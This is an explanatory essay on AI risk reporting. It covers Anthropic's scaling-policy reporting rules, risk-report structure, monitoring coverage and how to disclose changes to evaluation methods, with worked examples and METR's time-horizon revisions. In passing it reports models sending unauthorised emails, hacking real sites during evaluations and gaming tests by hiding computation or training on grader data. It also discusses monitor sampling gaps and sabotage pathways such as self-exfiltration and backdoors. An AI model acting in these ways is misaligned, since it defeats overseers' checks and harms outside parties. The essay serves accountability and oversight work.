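Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the three-month cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. Anthropic reported in 2024 that its latest round had finished three days late and that teams had used the delay to improve their elicitation. Some of the evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

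A company that relaxes a deadline just after missing it invites suspicion, and a three-day overrun is a poor reason for doubling an interval. The quality of testing is a much stronger reason, because hurried elicitation tends to produce low scores and is therefore likely to understate the danger. However, doubling the interval also means that a gradual change can go unexamined for twice as long.

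The same argument came up over the second draft of the EU Code, which Heuking's *The practical guide to general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates to 19 December 2024. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German lobby register, objected to a proposed requirement that providers report every six months on whether they were following their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks were adequate. The register entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), identifies the filer as Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, which sent the paper to the German economics ministry on 10 February 2025.

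Microsoft argued that such reports were "not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers and researchers into producing "redundant documentation". It wanted updates only when deemed necessary after "major shifts in a model's risk profile". The final Code partly matched this position, keeping the six-month interval only for reports on the most capable models.

The objection is fair where nothing has changed, but small changes can add up without any one of them being major. Suppose a developer treats a rise of ten points on its virology test as major, then releases four updates that each add four points. The score has risen by 16 points, but no report is due. Anthropic's 2024 rule addressed this by calling for a new assessment after six months of "accumulated post-training enhancements" (improvements made after a model's main training run) or a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing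 power adjusted for better algorithms).

A developer can reduce the problem by comparing each update with the last model it fully assessed rather than the last one it released. In the example, the third update would then trigger a report, at 12 points. This works for things the developer measures but does little to detect gradual changes in how customers use the model, so the developer still needs to report at some fixed interval. If little has changed, the report can be short.

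### Anthropic's rules of July 2026

Section 3.1 of Anthropic's current policy sets an interval of three to six months for risk reports, along with two triggers based on capability and risk. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a *coverage date* no more than 30 days before publication. It may mention later events, but the company doesn't guarantee that it covers them completely.

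Until July, a risk report had to cover every model on public release when it was published, so a launch the day before would have forced a late rewrite. Anthropic introduced the coverage date to avoid this. The date also helps readers, because they can see up to what point the report is meant to be complete. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) refers to "July 15th models", which suggests that 15 July was the coverage date of the August report. METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, so the review is not a verdict on the models Anthropic had in November.

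The coverage date can also delay public disclosure of a change by up to about seven months. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard the day after that date, the company could leave the change out of the report published 30 days later and describe it in the next one, up to six months after that.

Off-cycle updates are meant to shorten such waits for important new models. Anthropic owes one in two situations:

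- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed with regard to chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks of misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models it has publicly analysed for them. It then has 30 days to publish.

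An update analyses a single model, for instance by explaining how that model changes earlier conclusions, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Neither a change in safeguards nor an incident requires an update. Noteworthy changes in safeguards are generally reported in the next risk report. Anthropic can also publish more than it is required to. According to ETV Bharat, its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in November a separate report on the speed of AI progress inside Anthropic and on where the company stood in relation to its policy.

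### The rules applied to four releases

Suppose the hypothetical developer with the virology questions adopts these rules. It publishes a risk report on 1 March with a coverage date of 5 February, when its best model scores 60 percent. The next report is due by 1 September. In the meantime, it releases three models to the public and one to its own staff.

| Date | Release | Virology score | Is an off-cycle update due? |
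|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Small, cheap public model with lighter filters | 55% | No, because it is less capable than the model already analysed |
| 15 April | Public update of the main model, with a system card analysing its risks | 66% | Only if the developer considers six points significant |
| 10 June | Second public update, again with a system card | 72% | Only if the developer considers six more points significant |
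| 1 July | Model for the company's own research | 85% | Only if the developer finds much greater risk from misalignment or automated research |

The February model came out after the coverage date, so the March report may omit it. A risk report might not describe it until 1 September, more than six months after launch. If the lighter filters make this model easier to misuse than the stronger one, the risk to the public has gone up, but the off-cycle rules don't apply because they are based on capability.

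In April and June, the result depends on the word "significantly", which the policy does not quantify, and on which earlier models the new one is compared with. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy compared a new public model with those in the most recent risk report. Under that version, the June model is 12 points ahead, and the developer would struggle to call the difference insignificant. The current version extends the comparison to models that the company has analysed in a system card or another public document, so the June model is compared with April's and is only six points ahead. A developer could keep releasing models with gains of this size indefinitely, publishing a system card each time, without ever having to publish an off-cycle update. The public would still have the system cards, which may contain much of the same analysis, but would not get a fresh judgement of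 the overall risk until the next periodic report.

The July model's jump in virology does not require an update, because the trigger for internal models leaves out biological weapons. Whether an update is due depends on what the developer concludes about the other two risks, and when. If it decides on 20 July that they are significantly greater, it must publish by 19 August, seven weeks after its staff began using the model. If it still hasn't decided by 1 September, no update is due, and it may be able to leave the model out of the September report too, because that report has to include only internal models that the developer has found, by publication, to pose significantly greater risk. The one firm exception is for models in use for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

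The developer could close most of this loophole by counting the 30 days from when it first had good reason to suspect greater risk, much as New York does for incidents. It could also publish a dated list of its decisions that no update was due, each with a one-sentence explanation. Outsiders could then see that the developer had twice decided that six points did not require an update, and object.

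### How internal models came to be covered

Developers originally published reports when they released models, so an unreleased model normally had no report. This became harder to defend as developers began to rely on their own models for research and programming. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage addressed the danger from such internal use in October 2025. In February 2026, the company's new policy required risk reports to cover any internal model that Anthropic judged to pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic also had to publish a discussion of such a model within 30 days of that judgement.

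Williams and Freund welcomed the change because a model can be dangerous before public deployment. They added that no other frontier company explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way. In February the rule covered all the risks in Anthropic's thresholds, including chemical and biological weapons, but the company has since narrowed it to misalignment and automated research. Anthropic may think its own staff are unlikely to build chemical or biological weapons, although an unreleased model can also be stolen, and the same policy treats theft of a model's weights as a route to catastrophic harm.

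Under the rule, the August 2026 report covers an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. Axios reports that staff were using it and another model, Mythos 5, "heavily" for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. Without the rule, outsiders might never have learned that Model 2 existed.

This protection rests largely on a voluntary policy, which Anthropic revised four times between February and July 2026. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for legislation that would go further than the company's policy. His proposal of 30 November 2026, described in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, would require companies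 to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they begin to train it or deploy it internally. Under that rule, the invented developer would have had to assess its research model before 1 July instead of waiting until September.

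## Writing the periodic risk report

Section 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the fullest published specification of a periodic risk report. The writer first states which threats the company assessed, what evidence it has about its models and which safeguards are in place. The writer then judges the risk from each threat, the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it. After that, the writer sets out the company's plans and looks back at the previous report. Experts inside the company draft the text and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval.

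### Choosing and specifying the threats

A developer can't examine every way a model might do harm, so the policy requires it to state its criteria for choosing which to cover. The report must cover four threats: known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. (A misaligned system is, roughly, one that acts on aims its developer did not intend.) Anthropic restricts the report to the worst outcomes, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has a much lower threshold for severity.

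The writer then has to define each threat precisely enough that readers can tell whether the next report is describing the same one. Anthropic's February 2026 report does this fairly well for sabotage, which it defines as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. The company gives priority to cases that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about half or more. To anchor the likelihood of serious sabotage, the report rates it very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people review what they produce, and "highly plausible" if models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do.

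Later readers can compare the company with those two situations. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Claude Opus 4.8 reviews code changes at Anthropic and infers that people no longer do most of this work. If he is right, the company has moved some way from the first situation towards the second.

The definition of a threat can also change between reports. In February, the sabotage threat included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By August, Anthropic was calling it "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and, according to Mowshowitz, explicitly excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code. The February and August ratings therefore don't measure quite the same thing. Mowshowitz also thinks the narrower definition poorly fits events like the Hugging Face break-in, where he sees most of the harm as incidental to what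 the agents were trying to do.

### Cyberattacks and other omissions

Neither report has a chapter on cyberattacks, and Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that cyber operations are a core test for both OpenAI and Google. He adds that Anthropic has also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list.

Anthropic says it wants to focus on a small number of especially salient catastrophic risks. It addresses other concerns through its usage policy and research, and covers legal definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents. Mowshowitz reads this as an argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough. He understands the argument, but thinks that in practice the company has to deal with cyberattacks anyway.

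ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog, identifies cyber as the main driver of change in Anthropic's report. The immediate cause was a test in late July by the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran one challenge 122 times with internet access. In ten runs, models acted on their own against real targets. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which the institute was running without its normal safeguards. The report gives no cyber rating, so readers have to piece together Anthropic's view of cyber risk from the misalignment rating, the monitoring appendix and the incident lists. Anthropic's definition of catastrophe may justify omitting the rating, but the report should still have put the evidence in one place.

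Mowshowitz has proposed that risk reports include a section on risks not considered. This would take little work and make reports easier to compare. The writer would name each omitted risk, explain why it was left out, say which other document covers it and state what would bring it into the next report. Readers could then distinguish risks the company had examined and set aside from those it had overlooked, although the section couldn't list dangers that nobody has thought of.

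### Evidence about capabilities and behaviour

For every model the report covers, the policy requires results from capability tests, which show what the model can do, and alignment tests, which show what it tends to do. The company may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. It also promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, since a developer can usually find some evidence that its models are safe if it looks only for that.

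In the February report, Anthropic's evidence on sabotage concerns mainly Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model and the one its staff used most. The argument has four claims, which also appear in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on that model from the same month:

1. Dangerous hidden goals were unlikely from the start, judging by experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned research models even on purpose.
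2. The alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals, although it did find some misalignment in particular contexts.
3. The model could not have undermined that assessment. Anthropic supports this with tests of its ability to commit sabotage or hide messages, and with exercises on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.
4. The model has limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace, or to carry out long software tasks.

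The second claim depends heavily on the third, because a clean assessment is weak evidence if the model can fake it. If the fourth claim is true, it limits the damage even if the others are wrong, because a model with a secret goal would still struggle to plan and carry out anything complicated without being noticed.

The writer also has to address evidence that seems to contradict the report's conclusion. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Opus 4.6 sent emails without permission and quotes Anthropic's finding that, when using a computer's graphical interface, the model was at times "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon development". Anthropic nonetheless rated the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". These findings are compatible with the rating, which concerns sabotage that leads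 to catastrophe, because a model can behave badly without any lasting plan. But a reader who sees only the headline and the rating will suspect that Anthropic is hiding the real risk, so the writer should explain next to each bad finding why it did or didn't change the conclusion.

### Safeguards and how well they work

The policy calls for a description of the security, deployment and alignment safeguards in force on the coverage date and a discussion of their effectiveness. The description should also state whom a safeguard is not designed to stop. For example, ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's protection of model weights is designed to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with novel methods of attack.

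Figures on how much safeguards cover are much more useful than a list of the safeguards. Anthropic's April update on Claude Mythos Preview included a subsection on the effectiveness of its monitoring, and by August the company was publishing sampling rates. According to ai.rud.is, one of its monitors checks 25 percent of the potentially consequential actions taken through common coding tools, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. A second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week.

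These rates matter because Anthropic argues that a model attempting serious harm would probably have to try many times, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If the sampling is random and the monitor recognises everything it sees, a 25 percent rate gives a better than even chance of catching a model by its third attempt, while a 0.2 percent rate takes about 350 attempts to reach even odds. Other checks improve the odds, but the second-stage filter worsens them. Mowshowitz notes that it cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also removed most of the true ones. He adds that models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during Anthropic's evaluations, including three occasions on which they hacked real sites. Anthropic noticed only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

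Each of the four threat chapters in the February report, even the five-page chapter on automated research, has a standing subsection on changes to safeguards since the previous report. Other developers should copy this. If a report has no fixed place for changes and mentions none, readers can't tell whether nothing changed or nobody checked. A standing subsection requires the company to write "no change" when it has none to report, and that statement can later be shown to be wrong.

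### From evidence to the remaining risk

For each threat, the writer now estimates the risk that remains after safeguards. The policy also requires the writer to discuss whether the company has crossed the relevant threshold and, where applicable, meets the matching standard of protection. For sabotage, the standard is a "strong argument" that AI systems will not make a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. In his commentary on the policy, Mowshowitz asks who decides whether an argument is strong. Anthropic currently decides, subject to whatever outside review it arranges.

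In February, Anthropic reached its sabotage rating by examining eight pathways to harm. A model could do poor safety research in general or undermine particular projects. It could plant back doors in code or poison training data for the benefit of later models. It could copy itself out of the company or run unnoticed inside it. It could also sabotage research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

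Working through specific pathways lets a reader dispute the reasoning on back doors without having to dispute everything. But the real danger may not be on the list. Anthropic added a short discussion of other pathways in February, and in August it claimed outright that its threat modelling was sufficient. Mowshowitz rejects that claim and compares the pathways to a test set in machine learning, which shows how a system handles new cases only if the designers didn't use it during development. Anthropic built its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, so good results on them are weak evidence about a ninth. A longer list would not solve this. Incidents are better evidence, and a report should state whether each one fits a listed pathway. If several don't, the list is inadequate.

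### How the August report divides misalignment risk

In the August report, which The Next Web dates to 14 August 2026, Anthropic replaced the four claims with a more formal structure. It defines misalignment risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computation after safeguards have done their work. It sets aside misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately, which it considers a low risk, and harm through unlisted pathways. The company divides the rest into three types:

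- Known misalignment is a form that the company has reason to think probably exists, for instance because it has seen examples.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model across a broad range of inputs, so it would probably show up in training or testing.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

The risk from each type is the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the fraction of that harm which safeguards fail to prevent. With *p*, *h* and *u* for these three factors, the total is

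*R* = *p*₁*h*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃*u*₃.

Anthropic's arguments about the factors are qualitative. The numbers below are invented to show the method. On their scale, 1,000 units of harm is the worst catastrophe considered.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
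| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.02 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | | 1.1 |

The harm in the first row is certain but mild. The harm in the second is extremely unlikely but contributes the most, because it would be disastrous and safeguards would stop only half of it. In its actual argument, Anthropic similarly claims that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to contain it, so nearly all the reassurance comes from the low probability. Mowshowitz disputes even "somewhat likely", arguing that a company that had failed to detect the problem is unlikely to have contained it.

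Suppose the developer now discovers that a monitor has been skipping an unusual kind of conversation, the only kind in which this context-dependent misalignment would appear. The fraction unmitigated in the third row rises from 0.1 to 0.3, that row's risk from 0.4 to 1.2, and the total from 1.1 to 1.9. A good report would read roughly like this: "We raised one factor, the unmitigated fraction for context-dependent misalignment, from 0.1 to 0.3 because we found a gap in monitoring. The other eight factors are the same. The gap already existed when we published our last report, so that report's total should also have been 1.9." Without the last sentence, readers would conclude that the danger had grown by about 70 percent in the past few months, when only the developer's knowledge had changed.

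A discovery can also move risk from one row to another. When testers find a hidden fault, it moves from unknown to known misalignment. The figure for unknown misalignment may then fall, although finding one hidden fault is usually a reason to suspect more. The report should therefore list anything that has moved between rows.

More seriously, the factors are not independent. Anthropic's first claim in August is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning they are unlikely to be good at getting around the company's oversight unnoticed. The company accepts that many of its other claims fail if this one is false. In the invented example, if a model were good at hiding, the probability of pervasive misalignment might rise to 0.01 and the unmitigated fraction to 1 in both unknown rows. That one mistaken assumption would raise the total from 1.1 to 14.2, about 13 times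 as much. A writer who changes one factor should check which others rest on the same evidence.

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He also thinks context-dependent misalignment could be especially dangerous, since a model might be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it. Both objections are fair, but the formula is useful for reporting changes even with rough estimates, because to use it the company has to identify which part of its argument has changed.

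### What "very low" means

Anthropic does not attach a probability to "very low" or "low". Mowshowitz concludes that the choice between them is bound to be a matter of feel. Ordinary risk management often defines such terms with numbers. The *FY 26 Likelihood Rating Scale*, which the University of Massachusetts uses for its own risks, defines "low" as a probability of 25 to 50 percent, or once every two to five years. A reader who applied that definition to a report on catastrophic AI risk would be alarmed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, finds that new AI safety practices are often inconsistent with established risk management, and undefined ratings look like an example.

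Anthropic uses its risk ratings somewhat inconsistently. The February summary table uses three phrases for the four threats, starting at a plain "very low" for automated research, but the sentence just below the table calls the risk "low" for all four. The ratings also combine the size of a risk with confidence in the estimate, so a reader can't determine either from the rating alone. When Anthropic raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, it attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

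The company has reasons for avoiding numbers. It states that the probabilities are hard to assess for automated research and that its staff don't agree on a specific likelihood. It calls novel weapons an "inherently uncertain" threat. A figure like 0.3 percent would look like a measurement when it was a guess, and critics would quote it for years.

Anthropic did publish probability ranges for novel biological weapons in August. As Mowshowitz quotes them, the chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt is 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds is 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon is 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for one actor. The report's overall range is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches if there are ten actors. Mowshowitz considers several of the inputs far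 too low, especially the chance of use, which includes accidents.

That disagreement is the best argument for publishing ranges. Mowshowitz could say which number he rejected and why, which he couldn't have done if the risk had only been called "low". A developer can keep the word for the headline, define it by a range and state its confidence separately. If it can't agree on a range, it should publish the spread of its experts' estimates. Policymakers ought to know when estimates differ by a factor of 400, as they do in the range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50.

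### Overall risk, benefits and plans

The policy next calls for an overall assessment but has no rule for combining the threats. If each of four threats independently had a 1 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 4 percent. The threats in these reports are probably linked, though, since automated research could speed up all the others. The writer should at least state whether the overall rating describes the worst single threat or all of them together.

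In the February report, Anthropic describes both the marginal risk, which its systems add to that from other developers, and the absolute risk that would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. If a competitor already sells an equally capable model without filters, releasing another one may add very little marginal risk even though the absolute risk is high. If every developer reported only marginal risk, each could truthfully call its own contribution small every time while the total kept rising.

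Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. The company must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk. If it judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If it relies heavily on the marginal argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

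The determination on benefits is the hardest part of the report to test. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because the risks were low and its position as a leading company let it promote beneficial uses, make safety practices workable and inform the world about AI. Mowshowitz sees some merit in such claims but observes that the company can't be objective about them. A writer can make this part more useful by stating what would reverse the conclusion. If the company would also continue at "medium" risk, readers should know that the test did not depend much on the rating.

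The report ends with plans, which the writer should phrase so that readers can later check whether they were met. On sabotage, Anthropic wrote in February only that it hoped "to improve assessments and mitigations over time", which is too vague for anyone to show that it failed. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of goals, is better because it has dates. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the policy, the goals for 1 January 2027 include world-class internal teams for attacking the company's own safeguards. "World-class" is vague, but the date tells readers when to ask about it. The policy describes these goals as targets for public grading rather than hard commitments.

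### Looking back at the previous report

Under the heading "Review of past Risk Reports and decisions", Anthropic's policy requires three things.

The company must describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report, including temporary departures from what it described there, and their effect on the overall risk. Elsewhere in the policy, it promises to keep its practices in line with the published description or report the deviation. ai.rud.is describes a lasting change and a temporary one from the August report. The company is moving towards keeping data from the most capable models for 30 days so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests. A bug also weakened a defence against outsiders training rival models on Claude's output for a few days.

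The company must also revisit decisions it made between reports to use relevant models internally, and explain how it made them and whether they still look reasonable in light of new information. Mowshowitz describes the review of Model 2, the internal model in the August report, as much shorter than the review for a public release. It consisted mostly of discussions among key staff, and the evidence came mainly from earlier versions of the model. The company then began with limited use in places with better controls. He welcomes the procedure but wonders whether the main review should come before widespread internal use.

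Finally, the company must report changes to its roadmap and any goals it failed to meet. Reporting the changes matters because a company can avoid missing a goal by rewriting it first. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it.

None of the three items covers a changed test, a changed threshold, a changed threat model or a mistake in the last report's conclusions. A developer could comply with all of them and never explain why a rating went up. In August, Anthropic disclosed more than this list requires, including a correction to one of its February ratings. A writer who uses the policy as a template should still add the missing items.

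### A checklist for the next comparison

The writer should fill in these fields in every report, in the same order and even when nothing has changed.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage date, models in scope, models grouped together and the reason |
| Threat models | Exact definition of each threat, with any change in wording or scope since the last report |
| Omitted risks | Each risk left out, the reason, where else the company covers it and what would bring it in |
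| Pathways | Pathways added, removed or merged, and incidents that fit none of them |
| Evidence | Test version, settings and score for each model, with the previous model's score under the same conditions where available |
| Contrary findings | Each bad result and why it did or didn't affect the rating |
| Safeguards | What was in force, its measured coverage, whom it is not designed to stop, and all changes and lapses with dates |
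| Argument | The main claims or factors, which ones moved, and which others depend on the same evidence |
| Rating | Old and new wording, the range each word stands for, and confidence as a separate entry |
| Cause of change | Model, test, threshold, safeguard, threat definition or new information about the past |
| Overall judgement | How the threats combine, absolute and marginal risk, and what would reverse the decision to continue |
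| Decisions between reports | Models put into internal use, the evidence at the time and whether the decision still looks right |
| Plans | Each goal with a date and a test of success, and the result for every goal in the last report |

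## Reporting a change in evaluation methods

A report can compare a new model with an old one only if the developer tested both in the same way. A developer that changes a test therefore has to measure how the change affects results, usually by retesting an older model with the new version.

### What each kind of change does to a score

New or corrected tasks can raise or lower a score. If the developer removes questions whose official answer is wrong, scores tend to rise, because models no longer lose points for being right. Adding harder tasks lowers scores. Closing a loophole lowers scores only for models that were using it, so a developer can't adjust every old result by the same amount.

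Better elicitation usually raises scores, sometimes by more than switching to a new generation of model does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test in which the model makes a demanding piece of code run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a speedup of 190 times with the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and 427 times with an experimental one. Mythos Preview achieved 399 times. The new model therefore looks about twice as good as the old one or slightly worse, depending on which Opus 4.6 score is used. Anthropic equates a speedup of 300 times with 40 hours of human work, a mark Opus 4.6 passed only with the experimental scaffold. Readers can see the scaffold's effect only because Anthropic reported both Opus 4.6 scores.

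A new grader or scoring rule can change the score even if the answers stay the same. This is the easiest change to check, because a developer that has kept the old answers can grade them again. The most important scoring rule now is how to treat cheating. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview moved its computation outside the part of the program that the test was timing. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such trials from the final scores, whereas METR normally counts cheating as failure. If a test reports an average, excluding these trials gives a higher score than counting them as failures.

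The developer may also have tested a different *checkpoint*, which is a version of the model saved during training, or a different configuration of the same model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights as two products, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has classifiers that pass risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity. This result is useful for judging the product, but a reader who applied it to the underlying model would badly underestimate what a thief could do with the weights.

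Dropping a saturated test lowers any average that included it. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, and its model scores 98 percent on two of them and averages 60 percent on the other eight. The overall average falls from 67.6 percent to 60 percent when the developer drops the two easy tests, although the model is the same. The developer should recalculate the old average without those two tests.

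When a developer replaces a test with a staff survey or expert judgement, it can no longer compare new results numerically with old ones, because a measurement such as a speedup can't be converted into an opinion. The developer can still keep some continuity by asking the same people about the old and new models in one survey.

### The procedure

A developer that has changed a method should take five steps:

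1. Describe the old and new methods side by side, with the test version, the number of tasks and attempts, the tools, the limits on time and computing, the scoring rule and the exact checkpoint.
2. Give the reason for the change, and say whether the developer decided on it before or after seeing the new model's score.
3. Re-score at least one earlier model, preferably the one on which the last report's conclusion depended.
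4. Publish the old and new values with their intervals.
5. State whether the conclusion about either model would differ under the old method.

The second step matters because testers often have several defensible methods to choose from. A tester who picks one after seeing the results can reach a convenient conclusion without doing anything that looks improper.

The third step is the expensive one, and it requires planning because the developer has to keep the old model and the old test in working order. When METR revised its test suite in January 2026, it could re-score only some of the models it had already scored, partly because companies had withdrawn some and others needed significant changes to the scaffold. A developer has less excuse for not re-scoring old models, since it decides how long to keep its own. If several things changed at once, the developer should also test one model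 with each change made separately.

When evaluation methods haven't changed, one sentence saying so is enough. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic states that it has "not modified their implementations" for its automated tests on known biological weapons. Anthropic considers performance on one virology task notable above 0.80, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 while Mythos Preview scored 0.81. A small change in method could easily have produced that difference, so readers need to know that the method stayed the same. They also need a confidence interval, because the difference could be due to chance.

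### A worked example

Model A scores 40 percent in the spring. By autumn the developer has improved its evaluation method and trained model B, which scores 70 percent under the new method. The developer then retests model A with the new method, and it scores 55 percent. Of the 30-point gain, 15 points come from the change in method and 15 from the difference between the models.

Even the remaining 15 points are uncertain. If each score comes from 100 tasks and the developer treats the scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

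√(0.55 × 0.45/100 + 0.70 × 0.30/100) ≈ 0.068,

or about 6.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 points and a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 28. Model B could be barely better than model A, or better by nearly the whole of the apparent gain.

The developer can often narrow this interval without further testing, because both models attempted the same tasks. Suppose model B solved 17 tasks that model A failed, and failed two that model A solved. The difference is still 15 points, but comparing the models task by task narrows the interval to about 7 to 23. The developer could publish those two counts without revealing anything about the tasks themselves.

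The split between method and model can also change if the developer tests model B with the old method. Suppose model B then scores 65 percent.

| | Old method | New method | Effect of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Model B | 65% | 70% | +5 points |
| Difference between the models | +25 points | +15 points | |

The 30 points now divide equally well into 15 for the method and 15 for the model, or 5 for the method and 25 for the model. If the new method added a search tool, the tool may have helped model A more because model A knew less to begin with. A new method can also help model B more. If the old tools had limited model B to 45 percent, the method would account for 25 points and the model for only 5. A developer that has re-scored only model A should therefore describe the 15 points as the difference between the models under the new method, not as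 the model's contribution.

Suppose the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at 50 percent, a threshold it chose when it was using the old method. Model A was below the threshold at 40 percent under the old method and is above it at 55 percent under the new one. The developer has to say whether model A should have had the stronger safeguards all along or whether 50 percent is the wrong threshold for the new test. Moving the threshold would be a second change that needs its own justification.

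The published notice could be this short: "We gave the models a search tool because people who misuse them would have one. The tool raised model A's score from 40 to 55 percent and model B's from 65 to 70 percent. Model B is over our 50 percent threshold by either method, but model A is over it only with the tool, so the conclusion in our last report would have been different under the new method."

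### METR's revisions to its time horizons

METR has published several revisions of its best-known measure in enough detail for outsiders to follow the effect of each. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a curve for each model, in which the probability of success on a task of length *t* is

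*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ).

Here *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and switched to different software for running the tests. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320 with no change to the model, and the 95 percent interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729. The changes were much larger for other models, with GPT-5's horizon rising by 55 percent and that of one version of GPT-4 falling by 57 percent.

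Both effects made progress look faster. Opus 4.5's horizon is 34 times that of this GPT-4 version on the old suite and 89 times on the new one. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but accepts the shift because it considers the new suite better overall. It published the old and new values together, so readers can see that the faster trend came from the revision.

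METR also tested the new software's effect separately. Its results for OpenAI's o3 form a complete version of the table in the worked example.

| o3's horizon in minutes | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 94 | 116 |
| New software | 78 | 119 |

The new software seems to lower o3's time horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raise it by 3 minutes on the new ones. The confidence intervals are wide enough that chance could explain much of these changes. But when METR compared scores task by task on the old suite, o3 did significantly better with the old software. If METR had run only the new tasks, it would have seen almost no effect.

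The next revision, on 3 March, corrected an error in METR's curve-fitting. A penalty on steep curves had made every curve too flat, which overstated the horizons of the strongest models. The fix lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent and affected earlier ones less. METR (2026) explained the error later that month and tested a range of other reasonable analysis choices on Opus 4.6, whose horizon was then about 12 hours. Using different curves changed the result by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

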